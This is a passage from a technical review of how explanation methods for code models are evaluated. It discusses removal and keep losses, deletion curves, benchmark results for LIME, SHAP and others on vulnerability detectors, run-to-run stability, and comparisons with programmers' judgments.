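6. Include a random selection of the same size. Cheng and colleagues averaged five random selections per program.

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (2021) shows the effect of explanation size. It presents a detector that uses GNNExplainer to point out suspicious statements, and reports that GNNExplainer is 12.3% to 400% more accurate than attention weights. The 400% gain is for explanations of one statement, where accuracy rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the 12.3% gain is for explanations of ten statements, where it rises from 0.65 to 0.73.

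The number of runs can also affect the comparison. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* ran SHAP on only 50 altered versions of each task description. The descriptions averaged about 30 words, and by Khati and colleagues' estimate, Kernel SHAP would need about 2,100 runs for that length. SHAP's poor results in part of that study may therefore reflect the small number of runs more than the method itself.

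### The score lost by removing or keeping a part

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually measure two changes in the prediction score f. For a program P and a selected part S, these are

removal loss = f(P) − f(P without S)

keep loss = f(P) − f(S)

A faithful explanation should have a high removal loss and a low keep loss. The two losses are graded versions of the tests for necessity and sufficiency. Cheng and colleagues call the removal loss "fidelity+". Their "fidelity−" is 1 minus the keep loss, so higher is better for both fidelity scores.

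Suppose that the full program has a score of 0.90 and two methods select different parts, X and Y:

| Part | Score without it | Score with it alone | Removal loss | Keep loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Y has the lower keep loss, but the prediction hardly depends on it. Like the log message in the addItem method, Y is sufficient but not necessary. X has a slightly higher keep loss, yet the prediction depends on it heavily. Comparing them by keep loss alone would select Y, the wrong part for a developer who wants to know what to change.

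The two parts also can't be independent. If they share no tokens, the program without X still contains Y. Y scores 0.88 alone, but the program without X scores only 0.30, so in that case the rest of the code must be pushing the model towards another output.

The keep loss can also be low for code chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues found this for graph-network detectors on real C and C++ functions, where the removal loss for random statements was low too. They concluded that the keep loss was misleading and relied mainly on the removal loss. Their test blanked the contents of all other statements but left the graph's edges in place, so the detectors may have responded to the shape of the function, or they may have flagged almost any input. Running them on a graph with every statement blanked would have helped to settle this.

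Both measures depend on how much code the explanation selects. Suppose that two methods rank the same four parts of a program, and a researcher removes the parts in order of importance:

| Parts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Second ranking | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The first ranking is better if each explanation has one part, and the second if it has two. A deletion curve avoids having to choose an explanation size by covering every size, and a lower average is better. An insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds the parts in the same order, so a higher average is better. The Interpreto library by Poché and colleagues offers both curves and ten attribution methods, making it easy to run several methods on one model under the same settings.

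### When the test matches the method's goal

A method that searches for code with a high removal loss will do well when researchers score it by removal loss. CFExplainer flipped the most predictions in Chu and colleagues' removal test, but it was the only method designed to flip them. Chu and colleagues made the cmparison fairer by giving all methods the same number of edges. Even so, the result shows only that CFExplainer achieves its goal, not that the other methods misdescribe the detector.

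SIVAND and WheaCha share the problem that each always passes the test it was built around. SIVAND only accepts a program that keeps the prediction, so it always passes a yes-or-no test of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues report that deleting SIVAND's selected code from the full program almost never changed the prediction. Their own method, WheaCha, requires such a change, so it always passes this test of necessity. The result still shows how rarely, in these models, code that suffices for a prediction is also necessary for it.

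One remedy is to score the explanations with a test that none of the methods used in its search. If the methods deleted tokens, the researcher can score their explanations by replacing tokens. Rabin and colleagues did something similar when they renamed the variables that often survived reduction. The remedy is only partial, because code that matters when deleted often matters when replaced too.

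Explanation methods can also be tested on a model whose behaviour is known. For example, a toy detector could flag a function exactly when it contains a call to `strcpy`, so a faithful method would have to select that call. Poché and colleagues use manually constructed models to check that the methods in their library work correctly. Such a test can expose a broken method, but a method that passes on a simple rule may still fail on a large network that combines many clues.

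### A benchmark of explainers for vulnerability detectors

Cheng and colleagues compared ten existing explanation methods and had none of their own to promote. The table shows their results for SySeVR, a recurrent network that classifies sequences of tokens. Each explanation has seven tokens. "Score lost" is the average drop in the score after the researchers altered those tokens, and "coverage" is the share of the tokens in the repaired lines that the explanation includes. LRP and DeepLIFT send a signal backwards through the network.

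| Method | Score lost, artificial code | Coverage, artificial code | Score lost, real code | Coverage, real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Best possible | not reported | 0.86 | not reported | 0.28 |

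On artificial code, DeepLIFT had the lowest score loss of the five methods but the highest coverage, so the methods' ranking depends on whether the goal is to find what the detector uses or where the flaw is. For two of the graph networks, DeepLIFT's explanations had the highest removal loss but covered fewer of the flaw-triggering lines than random selections did. The detector can cause low coverage, which is also why signal-aware recall tests the detector without an explanation method.

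LIME lowers the score most on both kinds of code. It calculates its scores from the effect of removing random tokens, which resembles the test. This similarity can't fully explain the result, because SHAP also removes tokens and does no better than LRP on the artificial code.

On real code, removing even LIME's seven tokens lowers the score by only 0.22. Either all five methods missed the important tokens, or the detector uses evidence from more than seven. A direct search for the seven tokens whose removal lowers the score the most would help distinguish these cases, although its result would again depend on how the researcher removes them.

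The best method also varied between detectors and datasets, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity alone is not enough to evaluate an explanation method. *Evaluating the effectiveness of local explanation methods on source code based defect prediction models* likewise finds that the methods it tests work on models that only count the words in a file, but may not be effective enough on others. This is plausible for LIME, because its linear fit suits a model in which each word contributes separately. A ranking of explanation methods therefore needs to be checked again on any new model.

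### Repeated runs

If a method's explanation changes from run to run, a single run can't be trusted. *Coca* (2024), which presents a competing method for vulnerability detectors, argues that small changes or even random noise can easily alter the explanations from LIME and SHAP.

There are three kinds of variation, and it helps to test them separately. The method may choose random variants of the program, the model may give random outputs, and the explanation may change after an edit that should make no difference, such as adding a blank line. To test the first, a researcher can keep the model's outputs fixed, run the method ten times with different random seeds and compare the selected tokens. If two runs select k tokens each, their overlap is

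overlap = (number of tokens in both selections) / k

Two random selections of k tokens from a program of n tokens overlap by k/n on average. For seven tokens out of 76, that is 9%. An overlap of 60% would be far above chance, but about three of the seven tokens would still differ between runs.

Some instability is harmless. If the seventh and eighth tokens in a ranking have almost the same score, they may swap places from run to run. In the toy case where either A or B is enough for the prediction, a method that returns one of them at random will look unstable even though both answers are correct. Reporting each score with its spread, or listing all the alternatives found, is more informative than a single overlap figure.

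Perfect stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, ddmin returns the same part every time, even if another part would have worked equally well. WheaCha's retraining experiment varied the model, so it doesn't show how much a method's explanations vary on one fixed model.

### Agreement between methods

If two very different methods select the same code, it is tempting to conclude that both have found what the model uses. Rabin and colleagues made this comparison between SIVAND and attention. For each reduced program with k tokens, they took about k tokens with high attention in the original and counted how many were the same:

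| Model | Average share of the reduced program's tokens that also had high attention |
|---|---|
| code2vec | 64.0% |
| code2seq | 72.6% |
| Transformer | 85.9% |

The paper describes the result in two ways. In discussing the onCreate example, it says code2vec's attention is only poorly correlated with the essential tokens, but in the results section it says the methods share a large portion of tokens. The overlap results don't include a comparison with random tokens, which would have shown which description fits better. For code2vec, the reduced programs kept about 38% of the original tokens, so a random selection of the same size would share roughly 38% of its tokens with them. An overlap of 64% is clearly higher, but less impressive than it first appears.

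The transformer's higher figure is harder to interpret because SIVAND was not allowed to delete any variable in that task. If the transformer gives most of its attention to variables, part of the overlap comes from this rule and would occur even if SIVAND had deleted non-variable tokens at random.

Wang and colleagues found much less agreement. They took the features that each method ranked highest and checked whether these included every token of WheaCha's explanation. Integrated gradients, one of the methods they tested, adds up the model's gradients while scaling the input up from a blank starting point. These are the percentages of programs whose WheaCha explanation was fully covered:

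| Model | Attention, top 10% | SHAP, top 10% | Integrated gradients, top 10% | Attention, top 90% | SHAP, top 90% | Integrated gradients, top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 52.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 69.2 | 55.2 | 27.9 |
| seq-GNN | 41.4 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 |
| GGNN | 38.2 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 61.2 | 65.2 | 23.2 |
| CodeBERT | 42.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 63.1 | 73.6 | 29.5 |

A ranking fails this test if it misses any of an explanation's tokens, so one that includes seven of eight fails just like one that includes none. The test can also be impossible to pass, since the top tenth of a 60-token method is only six tokens and an explanation can be longer than that. This makes attention's results for code2vec surprisingly good, because half of the explanations in that sample had at least eight tokens and half of the methods had no more than five statements. The results could be explained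 if the researchers ranked code2vec's paths instead of its tokens. Each path has a token at both ends, so a tenth of the paths can include much more than a tenth of the tokens.

The figures for integrated gradients are surprisingly low. A random ranking would place all eight tokens of an explanation in its top 90% about 40% of the time, but integrated gradients did so for less than 30% of programs. For the rest, it ranked at least one of these tokens in the bottom 10%, perhaps because it scores that token as evidence against the prediction.

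It is also unclear which programs the last two rows describe. Wang and colleagues say they used only explanations that passed their brute-force check, which left out GGNN and CodeBERT.

Neither comparison ranks the methods by faithfulness, because each uses one explanation method as the standard for another. Wang and colleagues explicitly treat WheaCha's explanations as the ground truth. But the methods measure different things, so their explanations can differ and still describe the model correctly. For example, when either of two statements is enough for the prediction, SHAP gives each half the credit, while SIVAND keeps one and removes the other.

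Agreement can be misleading too, since two methods may select the same tokens because they share a weakness, such as reacting strongly to incomplete code. Disagreement is more useful as a reason to test further. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a detector flagged a function in curl, a tool for transferring data, where the programmer had written `len -= cut` instead of `len -= cut + 1`. Five methods gave different explanations, and none selected that line. The next step would be to remove each selected part, and then the faulty line, and compare the removal losses.

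### Comparing explanations with programmers' choices

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* compares explanations with the words that people consider important. Two experienced programmers marked the essential words in 1,138 descriptions of Python tasks, which took 192 hours including a check by a third programmer. They marked about seven of the 30 words in an average description. The researchers then applied up to twelve measures of importance to six language models. They call all twelve measures "attention", although only six of the measures use the models' attention weights.

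The study includes two methods that change the input. SHAP deletes words, while BERT masking replaces one word at a time with a word suggested by the language model BERT, has the code model write a new program and measures how much its text differs from the original output. The table shows the average F1 score for agreement with the programmers, in percent, for the five models other than GPT-4. It includes the two input-changing methods and one of each other kind:

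| Measure | Top 5 tokens | Top 10 tokens | Top 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| SHAP | 30.6 | 41.5 | 48.0 |
| Gradient × input, while writing code | 38.3 | 47.9 | 49.2 |
| Last-layer attention weights, while writing code | 30.9 | 47.2 | 51.4 |

Only BERT masking agreed especially well with the programmers. SHAP, which also changes the input, agreed with them less than all four gradient measures did for the top 5 and top 10 tokens, so methods that change the input do not generally match people best. The differences nearly disappear at 20 tokens because that many cover most of a typical description.

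The researchers conclude from the low agreement that language models don't reason about programming tasks as people do. However, agreement had little to do with how well a model could program. With BERT masking and ten tokens, CodeParrot had the highest agreement of the six models (52.3%) but solved only 3.6% of the tasks, while GPT-4 had the lowest (46.0%) and solved 67%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may use the descriptions differently. The wording of its output may also have varied from run to run, which could have made unimportant words look important by chance.

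They also examined 211 incorrect programs and judged that the importance scores could explain 57 of the errors, or 27%. In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but the program required at least one "b". None of the highest-scoring words came from the phrase "followed by zero or more". This is a reasonable clue, but the researchers don't report how often a model ignored equally important words and still wrote a correct program. In 25 of the 57 cases, the model gave weight to the right words but misunderstood them. For example, "bell" scored highly in a request for a Bell number, but the program calculated a factorial. Ignored words can therefore explain at most the other 32 errors, or 15% of the 211.

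People's ratings ranked the methods differently again. The researchers showed 22 students highlighted task descriptions for CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked how well the highlighting matched their own attention. On a scale from 1 to 7, SHAP scored 5.13, gradient × input 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. Yet for the same model and number of tokens, SHAP had agreed less with the marked words (41.1%) than gradient × input had (49.2%). The ratings covered only eight tasks and did not include BERT masking. After seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked trust in the model.

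Eye tracking records where programmers look, so researchers don't have to ask them which code they consider important. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) found no significant relation between SHAP scores and programmers' eye movements. The models may have used different code from the programmers. But people also look longer at code they find confusing, not only at code they consider important, and SHAP may not have captured what the models used.

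How well an explanation agrees with people's judgments depends on both the model and the explanation method. If a detector relies on a function's length or an irrelevant name, an unfaithful explanation that highlights the flaw in the code will look more correct to a programmer than a faithful one. Disagreement with people is therefore evidence about the model only if independent tests support the explanation, and FeatureSHAP's noise test is too narrow to provide that support.

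Ratings also reflect how an explanation is presented. *Scholia An XAI Framework for APR* describes two new ways to explain automatic program repairs, a written explanation and a visualization of how the repair develops. It compares them with SHAP in a survey of 106 participants. Both formats build on attribution scores, so they may make the scores easier to understand without making them more faithful.

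### Finding defective models

Wang and colleagues ran two user studies of WheaCha, and the first didn't compare explanation methods at all. It tested a tool that uses WheaCha's explanations to find similar methods in the training data. The 32 participants, all data scientists at a technology company, saw four methods, each with the five closest training examples. They also saw examples from a simpler tool that compared whole syntax trees, and rated both tools from 1 to 5:

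| Statement | WheaCha-based tool | Whole-tree comparison |
|---|---|---|
| It finds training examples with similar structure | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Its explanations are accurate | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| It gives insight into how models work | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| I would feel comfortable using the model with it | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| It helps to debug and improve models | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The high ratings for accuracy show that the examples looked relevant, but not that they caused the predictions. Testing that would require retraining the model without them. Comfort received the lowest rating, and participants who scored it low said that even an accurate explanation was little help when the model seemed to use almost random features of the text. An explanation that makes people trust a poor model less is useful, so measuring success by higher trust can lead researchers to favor the wrong method.

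In the second study, which SPLASH lists with the 2023 version of the paper, participants had to identify defective models, a task with a right answer. The defective models included ones trained on wrong labels and ones that had learned a misleading pattern from biased data. Participants were far more accurate with WheaCha than with SIVAND, counterfactual explanations, integrated gradients or SHAP.

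This is better evidence of usefulness than ratings, including those from the three engineers in the Facebook study, because the researchers knew which models were defective, and an explanation that merely looked convincing could have led participants to the wrong answer. However, the result doesn't separate faithfulness from ease of use, since WheaCha gives a short, clearly bounded piece of code, whereas SHAP gives a list of scores that participants have to interpret.

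The type of defect matters as well. WheaCha is well suited to finding a single misleading name that a model relies on. But if the model relies on the length of a function, no short piece of code contains the reason, and WheaCha might return code that looks harmless. A fair follow-up study would include both kinds of defect, show explanations of equal length from every method, and have one group judge the models without any explanation.
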